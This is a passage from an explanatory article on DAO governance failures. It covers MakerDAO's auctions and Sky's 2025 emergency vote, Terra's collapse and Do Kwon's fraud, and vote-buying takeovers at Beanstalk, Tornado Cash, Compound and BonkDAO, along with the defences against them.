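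The money would not have been enough if the auctions had kept failing. After 16 March, every ether auction in Kjaeer's data, which run to November, covered its debt. The new settings cannot be the whole explanation, because calmer markets must have helped too. The first repairs also needed revision. In August 2020 the programmers found another risk and asked for an urgent cut in the lot size from 500 ether to 100, as MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) of 7 August records. A new version of the contracts that month capped the debt under auction at 20 million Dai, so that a wave of liquidations could not exhaust the keepers again.

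MakerDAO later replaced these auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. *StableSims* (2022) tested the new design in simulation. A keeper can borrow Dai, buy the ether, sell it and repay the loan in a single transaction, so keepers don't need their own stock of Dai. If the price falls too far or the auction runs too long, the auction stops and has to be restarted, so a lone bidder can no longer get the ether for nothing because no other bids arrive.

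This was a gain for automation, but MakerDAO also came to depend on assets that its code could not control. On 1 April 2020, borrowers had created 90 percent of all Dai against ether. By November 2023, loans against cryptocurrencies made up only 24.6 percent of Dai's reserves, according to S&P Global, though the two figures measure slightly different things. After the crash, the Foundation had argued that "Centralized assets do not make the Protocol itself centralized." That is true of the voting, but MKR holders cannot recover the dollars by voting if the issuer of a dollar token refuses to redeem it.

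### Sky and the emergency vote of 2025

In April 2020 the Foundation said its ultimate goal was full decentralization and its own dissolution. Five years later the organization was called Sky and had newer tokens, SKY and USDS, alongside MKR and Dai. But its founder, Christensen, was still at the centre of its disputes. He wanted a simpler system in which SKY holders would mostly delegate decisions to what he called Core Executors.

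On 18 February 2025, three groups working for Sky put an emergency proposal to a vote outside the normal schedule. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) said the proposal was meant to protect against "potential governance attacks". It passed the same day. It shortened the timelock, which had been 30 hours earlier that month, and made it easier to borrow USDS against MKR. Chainflow's *The MakerDAO Governance Attack and the Debate Around Governance Transparency* reports that the ceiling on such loans rose from 20 million to 45 million USDS. Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle ‘governance attack’* reports that PaperImperium, a pseudonymous critic at the governance firm GFX Labs, said holders could now borrow up to 80 percent of their tokens' value instead of 50.

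If the borrowing limit is 50 percent of the collateral's value, MKR would have to lose half its value before the largest permitted loan exceeded its collateral, whereas a fall of one fifth is enough if the limit is 80 percent. MKR is also poor collateral for Sky because it is likely to lose value just when Sky is in trouble and needs to sell it.

Christensen defended the change as necessary to stop a takeover, and he accused PaperImperium of cooperating with investors who wanted influence over Sky. PaperImperium denied this and said the change had to do with Christensen's own loans. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that he had large loans on two other lending services, Aave and Morpho, with MKR as collateral. The new terms let him move this debt to Sky, "where his collateral can vote", as PaperImperium put it. Defenders of the proposal replied that it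 did not favor borrowers, since it also raised the yearly charge on these loans from 12 percent to 20.

Both accounts could be true. If rivals could force the sale of a founder's tokens and buy them, easier loans for the founder would protect the existing leadership. Whether that also protected Sky depends on whether the rivals meant to damage it or only to run it differently, and voters had little evidence to judge by. Chaos Labs (2025), which advised Aave on risk, complained the next day that Sky had given minimal explanation, and recommended lowering Aave's cap on MKR borrowing to a single token. PaperImperium also claimed that both the account and GFX Labs had been banned from Sky's forum.

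In April 2025 there was a further poll of holders on whether to lengthen the timelock from 18 hours to 48 and cut the ceiling on new loans against MKR from 45 million to zero. Sky (2025) described the poll as partly "operational maintenance".

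## Terra: the collapse of an algorithmic stablecoin

In 2020 Terraform Labs launched TerraUSD, an algorithmic stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar. Its price depended on a smart contract that exchanged it for a second token, Luna, which the contract could create without limit. TerraUSD had no collateral like the ether behind MakerDAO's loans. In the spring of 2022 the two tokens were together worth more than $50 billion, but by mid-May both had lost nearly all their value.

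Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform in 2018 and built the Terra blockchain to run the tokens. Luna was also Terra's governance token. Validators, who add new blocks to the chain, had to pledge Luna as a deposit they could lose for misconduct. Other holders could assign their Luna to a validator for a share of the rewards.

### One TerraUSD for one dollar of Luna

Users could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna at any time, and a dollar's worth of Luna for one TerraUSD. The contract destroyed the tokens it received and created the ones it issued. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one million TerraUSD for $980,000, exchange them for $1 million of Luna and sell the Luna, making $20,000 before fees. The purchase pushed up the price of TerraUSD, and the exchange reduced its supply.

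The amount of new Luna depended on Luna's price:

Luna issued = TerraUSD redeemed ÷ price of one Luna in dollars

About 350 million Luna existed on 9 May 2022, according to yyctrader's *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack*. Suppose holders redeem 1 billion TerraUSD, starting each time from that supply, and Luna's total market value stays the same, so issuing new tokens only lowers the value of each one.

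| Price of Luna | Value of all Luna | New Luna issued | What the new Luna would fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $28 billion | 12.5 million | $966 million |
| $5 | $1.75 billion | 200 million | $636 million |
| $0.10 | $35 million | 10 billion | $34 million |

The contract never runs out of Luna, so it can honour every redemption on paper, but people who redeem want dollars and must find buyers for the Luna. At a Luna price of 10 cents, they receive ten billion tokens and cannot get more than $35 million for them unless new buyers arrive. About 18.5 billion TerraUSD existed before the crash, so Luna's total value fell below the claims on it once its price dropped below about $53. Anyone who expects this has a reason to redeem early, and Luna's owners have a reason to sell before the new tokens reach the market. Luna's price then falls, so the next redemption creates even more of it.

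In theory, nothing special has to happen when Luna's price falls to $53. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, compares TerraUSD to a bond that its owner can convert into a company's shares. If shareholders have already allowed for the conversion in the price they pay, the share price need not fall when the conversion happens. But the paper finds from social media discussions that many investors had valued Luna with little thought for the TerraUSD outstanding. When Luna's total value fell below that of the TerraUSD outstanding, they took it as proof that there was not enough Luna to cover everyone's TerraUSD.

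### Anchor

Most of the demand for TerraUSD came from people who wanted the interest paid by Anchor, a lending program that opened on Terra in March 2021. Anchor paid depositors 19.5 percent a year, while the main lending programs on Ethereum paid 2 or 3 percent on other stablecoins in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD. According to Liu and colleagues, most of the accounts that ever used Anchor did so on their first day on Terra.

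Anchor did not earn enough to pay this. It charged borrowers interest but also rewarded them with its own token, ANC. Liu and colleagues found that, after counting the reward, borrowing always cost less than deposits earned. Some users therefore borrowed TerraUSD and immediately deposited it again, and these loans made up 20 to 60 percent of all borrowing.

A reserve covered the difference. Terraform put $71 million into it in July 2021. In February 2022 the Luna Foundation Guard, which Kwon had announced a month earlier to defend TerraUSD's price, added $510 million. Both raised the money by turning Luna into new TerraUSD. By April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, which would use up $510 million in 85 days.

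Staking Rewards' *Terra*, a commentary from the week of the crash, defended Anchor's original plan by pointing out that start-ups often lose money on early customers. The plan could work only if depositors moved on to other services on Terra and paid fees there, but few did.

Anchor was itself a DAO, and holders of ANC voted on its deposit rate. Their income grew with the size of the deposits, but if the subsidy brought down the system, most of the loss would fall on people who held Luna and TerraUSD. By March 2022 the danger was widely discussed in public. On 23 March the ANC holders voted to tie the rate to the state of the reserve, with a maximum change of 1.5 percentage points a month. The new rule took effect on 1 May, six days before the run began. Even with the largest possible cut every month, the rate would have taken 11 months to reach 3 percent.

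Staking Rewards, relying on one unnamed source, claimed that Anchor's team had wanted deeper cuts and that Kwon vetoed them. It also reported that most people at supposedly independent projects on Terra either worked for Terraform or needed its goodwill, which would make such a veto easy to enforce.

### The run of May 2022

Luna reached its highest price, $119, on 5 April, then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. On 7 May, two large accounts withdrew about 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. The first sent 45 million to the exchange Binance around five in the morning. The second moved 175 million to Ethereum at noon but did not sell it yet.

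At 21:44, Terraform removed 150 million TerraUSD from a trading pool on Curve, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, because it was preparing to open a new pool. This did not make TerraUSD harder to sell. Four minutes later, the first account withdrew its last 85 million and sold all of it on Curve in one transaction, which pushed the price 0.8 percent below a dollar. Other large holders, including the second account, then sold too, and the gap widened to 2.5 percent. Terraform's trading programs then bought enough TerraUSD to narrow it to 0.5 percent.

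The next day Kwon joked about the fall on Twitter, asking whether the lost peg was "in the room with us right now" (Locke, 2022, *The rise and fall Luna*).

The Luna Foundation Guard had about 80,000 bitcoin. Over the following days, the foundation and Terraform spent nearly all of it, along with some other stablecoins, on buying TerraUSD and Luna. The total was about $2.5 billion, or less than 14 cents for each TerraUSD in existence, and traders could see both the size of the reserves and the supply of TerraUSD. Late on 9 May, Luna's total value fell to that of the TerraUSD outstanding, withdrawals from Anchor sped up, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents.

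Staking Rewards argued that the foundation had bought too early. At close to a dollar each, $2.5 billion buys about 2.5 billion TerraUSD, but at 20 cents it buys 12.5 billion, enough to retire most of the supply. But waiting would have meant abandoning the one-dollar peg and leaving everyone who sold at 20 cents with an 80% loss.

#### The limit on redemption

Holders could not all use the exchange contract, because its fee rose steeply once the day's redemptions passed a limit. Terra had added the fee to protect its price feed. Without the fee, a trader could push Luna's price down on outside exchanges, redeem TerraUSD for more Luna, push the price back up and exchange the Luna for more TerraUSD than she had started with. The limit was $20 million a day in February 2021 and had risen to $293 million a day one year later. At the higher limit, redeeming 18.5 billion TerraUSD would have taken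 63 days.

During the run, the contract's redemption fee stayed close to the discount on TerraUSD. If a token sells for 90 cents and the contract charges 10 percent, redeeming it brings in no more than selling it, so traders had little reason to buy TerraUSD and push its price back up. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of the 12 billion TerraUSD in Anchor left through the contract. Alameda Research, a trading firm, was the only large Anchor depositor to use the contract heavily. It had close ties to the exchange FTX, where it could sell the Luna more easily than others could.

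On 11 May, with Luna at $3.67, Kwon endorsed a proposal to raise the limit to about $1.2 billion a day, as Fortune (2022) reported. The proposal would double the contract's pool and halve its recovery time. Kwon said there was "no way around" first absorbing the TerraUSD whose holders wanted to exit, according to CoinDesk (2022).

He was right that redemptions were too slow to restore the price. But redeeming $1.2 billion of TerraUSD in one day, with Luna at $3.67, creates 327 million Luna, almost as many as had existed two days earlier. The old limit would have allowed about 80 million before the fee began to climb. On 12 May, Terraform also proposed destroying nearly 1 billion TerraUSD that belonged to a community fund, according to CoinDesk's *Terra Proposes Token Burn and Increase in Pool Size to Stop UST* (2022). By then, The Block's *Terra outlines stablecoin support measures as Luna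 slides below 10 cents* (2022) had already reported a Luna price below the lowest in the table above.

#### The validators stop the chain

Each new Luna could also carry a vote. According to yyctrader, nearly 34 billion Luna existed when the price had fallen to two cents. At that price, a buyer could have bought 350 million tokens, as many as existed on 9 May, for $7 million. Only holders who pledged their Luna could vote, and much of the new supply was held by people trying to sell it, so a hostile buyer might not have needed a majority of all tokens. Terraform exchanged a large amount of its own TerraUSD for Luna to keep its position.

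The validators then stopped the blockchain for about two hours to install an emergency change to guard against such a takeover. It restarted at 01:45 on 13 May, Hong Kong time, and Forkast reported that the validators halted it again at 09:58. Fortune (2022) counted 4,089 blocks between the restart and the second halt. Terra also suspended the exchange of TerraUSD for Luna that day. Liu and colleagues put the final supply of Luna at 5.89 trillion, almost 17,000 times the supply on 9 May.

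One investor complained on Terra's forum that Kwon could have stopped the chain and trading much earlier. An early halt might have preserved some of Luna's value, but it would also have trapped everyone who wanted to leave, and validators had no published rule for when to halt the chain. When they did halt it, they said they were protecting control of the network. On the day of the first halt, small depositors still had about half or more of their money in Anchor.

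Kwon proposed a new chain without a stablecoin. The proposal won just over 65 percent of the vote on 25 May, and Kwon remained in charge. About 13 percent voted "no with veto", including Alexandru Ast, a validator who told Locke that he liked the idea of a new chain but wanted Kwon to step down.

### Who got out

Terra recorded every transaction publicly, so in principle someone with 500 TerraUSD could see large depositors withdrawing their money. To find out whether this public record had helped small depositors, Liu and colleagues collected 228 million transactions from October 2020 to 15 May 2022 and added trading records from 19 exchanges. They excluded accounts belonging to programs and intermediaries, and sorted the remaining Anchor depositors, about 160,000, by their balance before the run. They then estimated the share of its value each account had lost by the end of 13 May, counting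 anything the owner had moved out as saved.

| Balance before the run, in TerraUSD | Accounts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 37% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 32% |
| Over 10 million | 109 | 27% |

Holders of the largest accounts left first and had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. Holders of the smallest accounts, on average, kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps because they thought TerraUSD was cheap.

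Account size could be a proxy for skill, so the paper also includes a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. Among accounts of similar size, owners who had traded through more exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less, by about 4 or 5 percentage points for each additional exchange. Older accounts lost more, and their owners may have trusted TerraUSD because they had seen it recover once before. Together, these characteristics explained only about 12 percent of the variation in losses, and one person can own several accounts. But the differences by size are large, and it's hard to see how split accounts alone would produce them.

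Public records may have helped the large holders withdraw faster. In an earlier draft of the paper, Liu and colleagues argued that investors sped up the run by watching one another's withdrawals. They also thought it unlikely that one outsider had caused the run. Kwon and some analysts had suggested a deliberate attack, and an analyst at the data company IntoTheBlock told Locke that the timing of the large withdrawals was consistent with one. The data firm Nansen instead traced the pressure to seven large holders. Worry about the risk is enough to explain why they sold.

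The paper concludes that decentralized governance made Terra less stable. Its main evidence is the conflict between ANC holders, who gained from a high deposit rate, and Luna holders, whose tokens the rate put at risk. These incentives are clear, and the slow vote on the rate is consistent with them, but the paper doesn't compare Terra with a similar system under central management. A single owner of both Anchor and Luna would have had better reasons to cut the rate, yet Terraform, which came close to being that owner, kept paying the subsidy.

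### The people behind the algorithm

TerraUSD had lost its peg before. In May 2021 Luna fell from $16 to $4 after China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and TerraUSD dropped below 92 cents. It recovered within days, and Kwon presented the recovery as proof that the exchange mechanism worked without help.

Do Kwon had arranged for a trading firm, Jump Trading, to buy TerraUSD. The SEC alleged that Jump bought a net 62 million TerraUSD between 23 and 27 May 2021. Citing the SEC's complaint, Fortune (2023) reported that Jump made $1.28 billion from an arrangement with Terraform that let it buy Luna at a steep discount. The Block's *SEC fines Jump Trading subsidiary $123 million for propping up TerraUSD stablecoin* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a Jump subsidiary, Tai Mo Shan, agreed to pay about $123 million without admitting or denying the findings. That settlement cites about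 $20 million of purchases, well below the figure in the earlier complaint.

Liu and colleagues found that Terraform itself made nearly all the large redemptions in May 2021 and presumably kept the Luna, so it did not add to the selling. Terraform could afford this because only about 2 billion TerraUSD existed at the time. The rescue worked partly because nobody knew about it. Depositors saw the price return to a dollar, concluded that the mechanism was sound and put more money into Anchor. A year later, they knew that the foundation was buying and roughly how much it had left.

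Terraform also controlled the supply of TerraUSD. Twenty-six accounts created 90 percent of it, and nearly all of them belonged to Terraform or Jump, although traders were supposed to create the coin when its price rose above a dollar. Two proposals by Kwon in November 2021 converted about 89 million Luna from the community fund into TerraUSD, raising its supply from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion within days.

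Former employees told Locke that Kwon had run Basis Cash, an earlier algorithmic stablecoin that collapsed in 2020, under the name "Rick". When critics warned that TerraUSD could collapse too, he called them poor. He also said that seven directors jointly controlled the foundation's reserve through a multisig, but a member of the foundation's council later said that no multisig had ever existed.

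The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* that Kwon ran the foundation as an arm of Terraform, often spent its money without asking its council and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars. He also secretly controlled Mirror, a Terra program for trading imitation stocks that he had described as decentralized. The office adds in *Do Kwon Pleads Guilty To Fraud* that he used at least $145 million of stablecoins issued at the chain's launch, partly to fake payments and manipulate prices on Mirror.

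The civil case, which the SEC filed in February 2023, came first. In April 2024 a jury took less than two hours to find Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud. They agreed to pay more than $4.5 billion, including about $204 million from Kwon, according to the SEC's *Terraform and Kwon to Pay $4.5 Billion Following Fraud Verdict* (2024). Terraform was bankrupt by then, and the SEC spoke of returning only hundreds of millions of dollars to investors.

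Police in Montenegro arrested Kwon, who was carrying a false passport, and the country extradited him to the United States at the end of 2024. He pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy in August 2025, and on 11 December the judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The judge called it "a fraud of epic generational scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *Do Kwon Gets 15 Years for $40 Billion Terraform Fraud* (2025).

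Prosecutors put investors' losses at over $40 billion. Much of that was market value that holders could never have cashed out all at once, as the redemption arithmetic shows, but many people had used their savings to buy near the peak price.

### Would it have failed without the fraud?

Iron Finance's stablecoin, IRON, collapsed in June 2021, eleven months before TerraUSD. A holder who redeemed one IRON received about 75 cents in dollar-backed USDC and 25 cents' worth of a new token called TITAN. When large holders sold TITAN, its price fell and each redemption created more of it, just as with Luna. Redeeming 100 IRON created less than half a TITAN when the token traded at $60, but 2,500 when it traded at one cent. TITAN fell from above $60 to almost nothing in about a day.

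But IRON itself settled near 75 cents instead of falling to zero, because the USDC backing it was still there. In a run, whoever is in charge, the part of a stablecoin's backing held in its own sister token loses its value, and holders are left with the other assets. Terra had fewer of those, and its managers spent them trying to hold the price. This weakness existed before the secret support of 2021, but that support gave TerraUSD another year, in which it grew about ninefold.

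USDe, a stablecoin issued by the company Ethena, lost its peg during a market crash on 10 October 2025 and later recovered. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Ethena backs USDe with cryptocurrency and other stablecoins, and sells cryptocurrency futures, a position that gains value when prices fall. It continued to redeem USDe, reporting about $2 billion of redemptions within a day, and paid with assets it already held. Redemptions therefore reduced its assets and obligations together, without flooding the market with a second token.

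The damage came from an automatic rule at Binance that valued customers' collateral at the price on Binance's own exchange. Customers who had borrowed against USDe lost their positions when that price collapsed, even though the token was worth far more elsewhere. MakerDAO's borrowers had also depended on a price feed that was wrong during a crash. Binance's managers, unlike the MKR holders, decided to compensate customers and paid about $283 million for losses on USDe and two other tokens.

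## Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound: takeovers carried out by vote

Terra's validators halted their blockchain in May 2022 partly because its token, Luna, had become so cheap that an outsider might have bought control of the network. Any DAO with tradable voting tokens faces the same danger, because someone who acquires enough of them can vote to send themselves the treasury without breaking the DAO's rules.

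### What a takeover costs

A takeover pays if the attacker can get more out of the treasury than he spends on votes. Votes cost less than the price of the tokens, because he can sell the tokens again afterwards:

profit = money taken from the treasury − (price paid for the tokens − resale price) − fees

Suppose the DAO that maintains accounting software still has ten million tokens and $4 million in stablecoins, and about 650,000 tokens usually vote. Its token trades at $2. An attacker buys 700,000 tokens at an average of $2.20, because his buying raises the price, and proposes to send himself the $4 million. The usual voters cannot stop him even if they all vote against the proposal. The token then falls to 50 cents, and he sells. He could instead borrow the tokens for ten days at 20 percent a year and return them after the vote.

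| | Buying 700,000 tokens | Borrowing 700,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed at the start | $1,540,000 | $2,100,000 as collateral |
| Money back afterwards | $350,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Interest | none | about $7,700 |
| Cost of the votes | $1,190,000 | about $7,700 |
| Profit | $2,810,000 | about $3,992,000 |

The DAO's tokens were worth $20 million in total, five times its treasury, but the attacker needed only 7 percent of them. If he borrows the tokens instead of buying them, the lender bears the fall in price, but it is difficult to find that many to borrow.

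*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) compared the value of DAOs' treasuries with the value of the votes that holders had delegated. It left each DAO's own token out of the treasuries because that token would probably lose its value after an attack. By that measure, only Ampleforth's treasury was worth more than its delegated votes, about five times as much. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimated that swaying most votes in four large DAOs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming nobody else changed their vote.

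Small DAOs can be much cheaper to take over. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a summary of a Crypto News report, says that an attacker spent about $951 on votes at Term Labs and drained roughly $8.5 million from the vaults those votes controlled.

### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a dollar stablecoin called Bean and gave voting power to people who deposited tokens with it. According to the security firm Halborn, Beanstalk's emergency rule let a two-thirds majority bypass the standard process and carry out a proposal after 24 hours.

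The attacker got that majority with a flash loan, which a borrower takes and repays within one blockchain transaction. The lender needs no collateral because, if the borrower's program cannot repay by the end, none of the transaction's steps take effect. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had warned two years earlier that someone could capture MakerDAO this way. At the time, the lending service Aave charged a fee of 0.09 percent, or $900,000 on a loan of $1 billion.

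The attacker deposited some Bean, submitted the proposal and waited a day. On 17 April 2022, a single transaction then completed the takeover:

1. It borrowed over $1 billion.
2. It deposited the money in Beanstalk and received more than two thirds of the votes.
3. It called the emergency function, which counted the votes at that instant and carried out the proposal.
4. It collected Beanstalk's assets, repaid the loan and left the attacker with about $76 million.

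The 24-hour wait gave no protection because the attacker did not need the votes until it was over. Anyone who checked how votes were distributed during that day would have seen nothing unusual. According to its description, the proposal would donate money to Ukraine. The Paypers quotes Beanstalk's admission that it "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of votes. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the developers had added the flaw after the audit, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed this.

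Most reports put the loss at $182 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in stolen user assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. Bean fell to about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022).

After the attack, the developers switched off voting, paused the program and offered to let the attacker keep 10 percent if he returned the rest. They had no investors to bail them out, so they planned to restart Beanstalk by selling new debt, with earlier depositors recovering their assets gradually as Beanstalk repaid that debt. A multisig with at least nine key holders would own the program, and members would vote on a separate website whose results the code would not enforce (Beanstalk Farms, 2022). The team called this a "sub-optimal and temporary solution".

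### Tornado Cash: approval for code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools cryptocurrency from many people to hide where it came from. Its DAO passed a proposal by approving the address of a smart contract, and then ran the code at that address.

In May 2023 an attacker bought some of Tornado Cash's governance token, TORN, and submitted a proposal that looked like a copy of one voters had already accepted. Its supposed purpose was to penalize cheating by people who served the network. The new proposal's contract also contained a function for deleting itself. After voters approved it, the attacker deleted the contract and put different code at the same address. The replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones.

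DSHR's Blog (2023) compares such votes to a ballot measure in California, where people read a summary but vote on the text of a law. In this case, even reading the text was not enough, because the code that ran was different from the code voters could read. The code they could read did allow the proposal to delete itself, which a careful reader might have questioned.

Control of the DAO let the attacker withdraw TORN that members had locked up to vote. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 tokens, exchanged most of them for ether worth $890,000 and sent some of the proceeds through Tornado Cash to hide them. The mixer itself kept working.

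Within days the attacker submitted a proposal to give control back. Members were skeptical, according to Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*, but the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes to none. The attacker had enough votes to defeat any proposal, so the members regained control only because the attacker let them.

In June 2026 someone tried a similar disguise. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn* reports that a proposal described as a new fee structure would have replaced the DAO's governance address with one that began with the same 15 characters. The original address held $23 million of TORN. Outside researchers warned about the proposal after noticing that nobody had published the code.

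### Compound: was it an attack?

In July 2024, voters at Compound, an Ethereum lending service, approved Proposal 289, a transfer whose purpose and recipient were public. It would move 499,000 COMP, Compound's governance token, worth about $24 million in total, into a vault called goldCOMP for one year. The Golden Boys, a group led by a pseudonymous investor called Humpy, had designed the vault and would control it.

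Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed since May. The third passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with only 57 addresses voting, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) traced the winning side's tokens to 29 accounts. These accounts had received about 564,000 COMP from exchanges over four months and had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Opponents believed the winning side had about 325,000. It cast 82 percent of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes, which left opponents almost no time to find more votes.

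Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned of a possible coordinated attack. According to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations*, he complained that nobody had discussed the proposal on the forum beforehand and that the delegate behind it had not introduced itself. Another delegate, Wintermute, objected to the Golden Boys' control over the money.

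Humpy replied that a trust arrangement would restrict what the group could do with the tokens. According to The Web3 Telegraph's *Compound Governance Showdown*, the Golden Boys also pointed out that they had named the multisig's keyholders. The group had bought or borrowed its votes under the same rules as everyone else, and its opponents had already seen two attempts.

The vote was valid under Compound's rules, but it is still reasonable to call it an attack. The people who supplied the deciding votes were going to control the money, and they had split their tokens among 29 accounts, which made it hard to see how many votes they had. The restrictions offered other holders limited protection, because the group could outvote the holders relying on them. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reported that the price of COMP fell 6.7 percent after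 the vote. At about $48 each, the group's 564,000 tokens lost roughly $1.8 million in value, much less than the $24 million the group would have controlled.

The dispute ended in a bargain within two days. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that Compound offered a new staking product for COMP holders, designed partly to serve Humpy's interests. Humpy therefore got part of what he wanted through a vote that most regular delegates had opposed. Compound's voters later gave a guardian the power to veto proposals.

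### BonkDAO: 1 percent of the tokens

In July 2026 an attacker needed much less effort to empty the treasury of BonkDAO, which belongs to the holders of BONK, a dog-themed joke cryptocurrency. A proposal submitted on 30 June promised a new model of governance. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* notes that the proposal listed only two actions, one to add some metadata and the other to send 4.4 trillion BONK to an outside address. The transfer was in that list for a week, although Halborn calls it a hidden clause.

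BonkDAO's quorum was about 1 percent of all BONK. On the last day of voting, one account voted with 882 billion tokens, just enough to meet the quorum, and six other accounts also voted. The contract sent out the treasury, worth about $20 million, in the same block that voting closed, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*.

Halborn estimates that the votes cost about $4.4 million. The data firm Chainalysis, quoted in The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*, puts the cost at $8 million plus some borrowing. At the price implied by the treasury's value, 882 billion BONK was worth about $4.1 million, which is closer to Halborn's estimate.

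The treasury consisted of BonkDAO's own token, BONK. Feichtinger and colleagues had considered such treasuries less attractive targets, but this one held five times as many tokens as the quorum required. If the attacker had bought all the votes needed for the quorum, BONK could have fallen by 83 percent before his purchased tokens and the treasury's were together worth less than he had paid, ignoring fees and the difficulty of selling so many.

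Some observers denied that it was theft. One, quoted in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (2026), called it "a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value", but the comparison is weak. Someone who takes over a company usually has to buy most of its shares, and the remaining shareholders keep their claim on its assets. Here a holder of 1 percent took assets that belonged to all holders. DigixDAO is an example of a fair liquidation. Its treasury was worth more than all its tokens, and its members voted to dissolve it and return the ether to all token holders.

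### Defences and what they give up

Many DAOs take a snapshot of each account's voting power before voting opens. This would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk, because a flash loan must be repaid within the transaction in which it is borrowed. But a snapshot also shuts out defenders who buy or delegate tokens after it is taken. Feichtinger and colleagues found that many DAOs take the snapshot one block after a proposal appears, which gives members no time to react.

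An attacker can also sell his tokens once the snapshot has recorded his votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes weighting votes by how long people have held their tokens. This would have weakened the BonkDAO buyer, who had held his tokens for a day or two, more than the Compound group, which had been buying for months. It would also reduce the voting power of honest newcomers.

Users can withdraw their deposits during a timelock, but token holders usually cannot withdraw a share of the treasury, so they need a way to cancel the proposal or something to bargain with. In November 2023, members of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned DAO, had neither a veto nor enough votes to stop an attacker. But they had an earlier proposal that would lock the treasury forever, and it was due to take effect before the attacker's. Neither side wanted that, so the attacker backed down in return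 for about $10,000. Longer delays also slow urgent repairs, which is why MakerDAO shortened its timelock during the 2020 crash.

Other rules deal with late voting. Lido, a staking service, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day, and three of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. The researchers think either rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289. However, extensions slow decisions, and Lido's rule still lets opponents wait until the last minute to vote.

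A DAO can also limit how much one proposal may spend. With a 5 percent limit, the attacker in the example above could take only $200,000, which is less than the cost of buying the votes but far more than the cost of borrowing them. Voters must not be able to change the limit, or the attacker would vote to remove it first. But a fixed limit also prevents honest members from approving a larger payment.

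The strongest protection is a veto held by a guardian, usually a multisig, or by a standing emergency body like Arbitrum's. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attempts to capture DAOs by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But a guardian can also block a legitimate majority. At Venus, another lending service, a guardian cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury after most of the votes were in favour. It could have cancelled a popular reform, or a proposal to replace the guardian, in the same way.

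A guardian also has to pay attention. Yuan Finance had one, but it did not cancel the malicious proposal. In August 2026, the security team at the exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs and found that 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues listed Hifi Finance as a DAO without a guardian, in which three accounts each held more tokens than all the delegated votes combined. According to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi in October 2026, and about $1 million of collateral was gone soon afterwards.

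## Arbitrum: an elected emergency council and its use in 2026

Arbitrum's DAO has the kind of guardian that Hifi Finance lacked, and its powers are much wider than a veto. Members elect a Security Council of 12, any nine of whom can change the programs that run Arbitrum's blockchains without waiting for a vote. The main blockchain, Arbitrum One, processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and sends the results back to it. In March 2023, just before the launch of Arbitrum's governance token, ARB, Steven Goldfeder of the developer Offchain Labs told Fortune (2023) that the token was "a tool to give governance power over to users".

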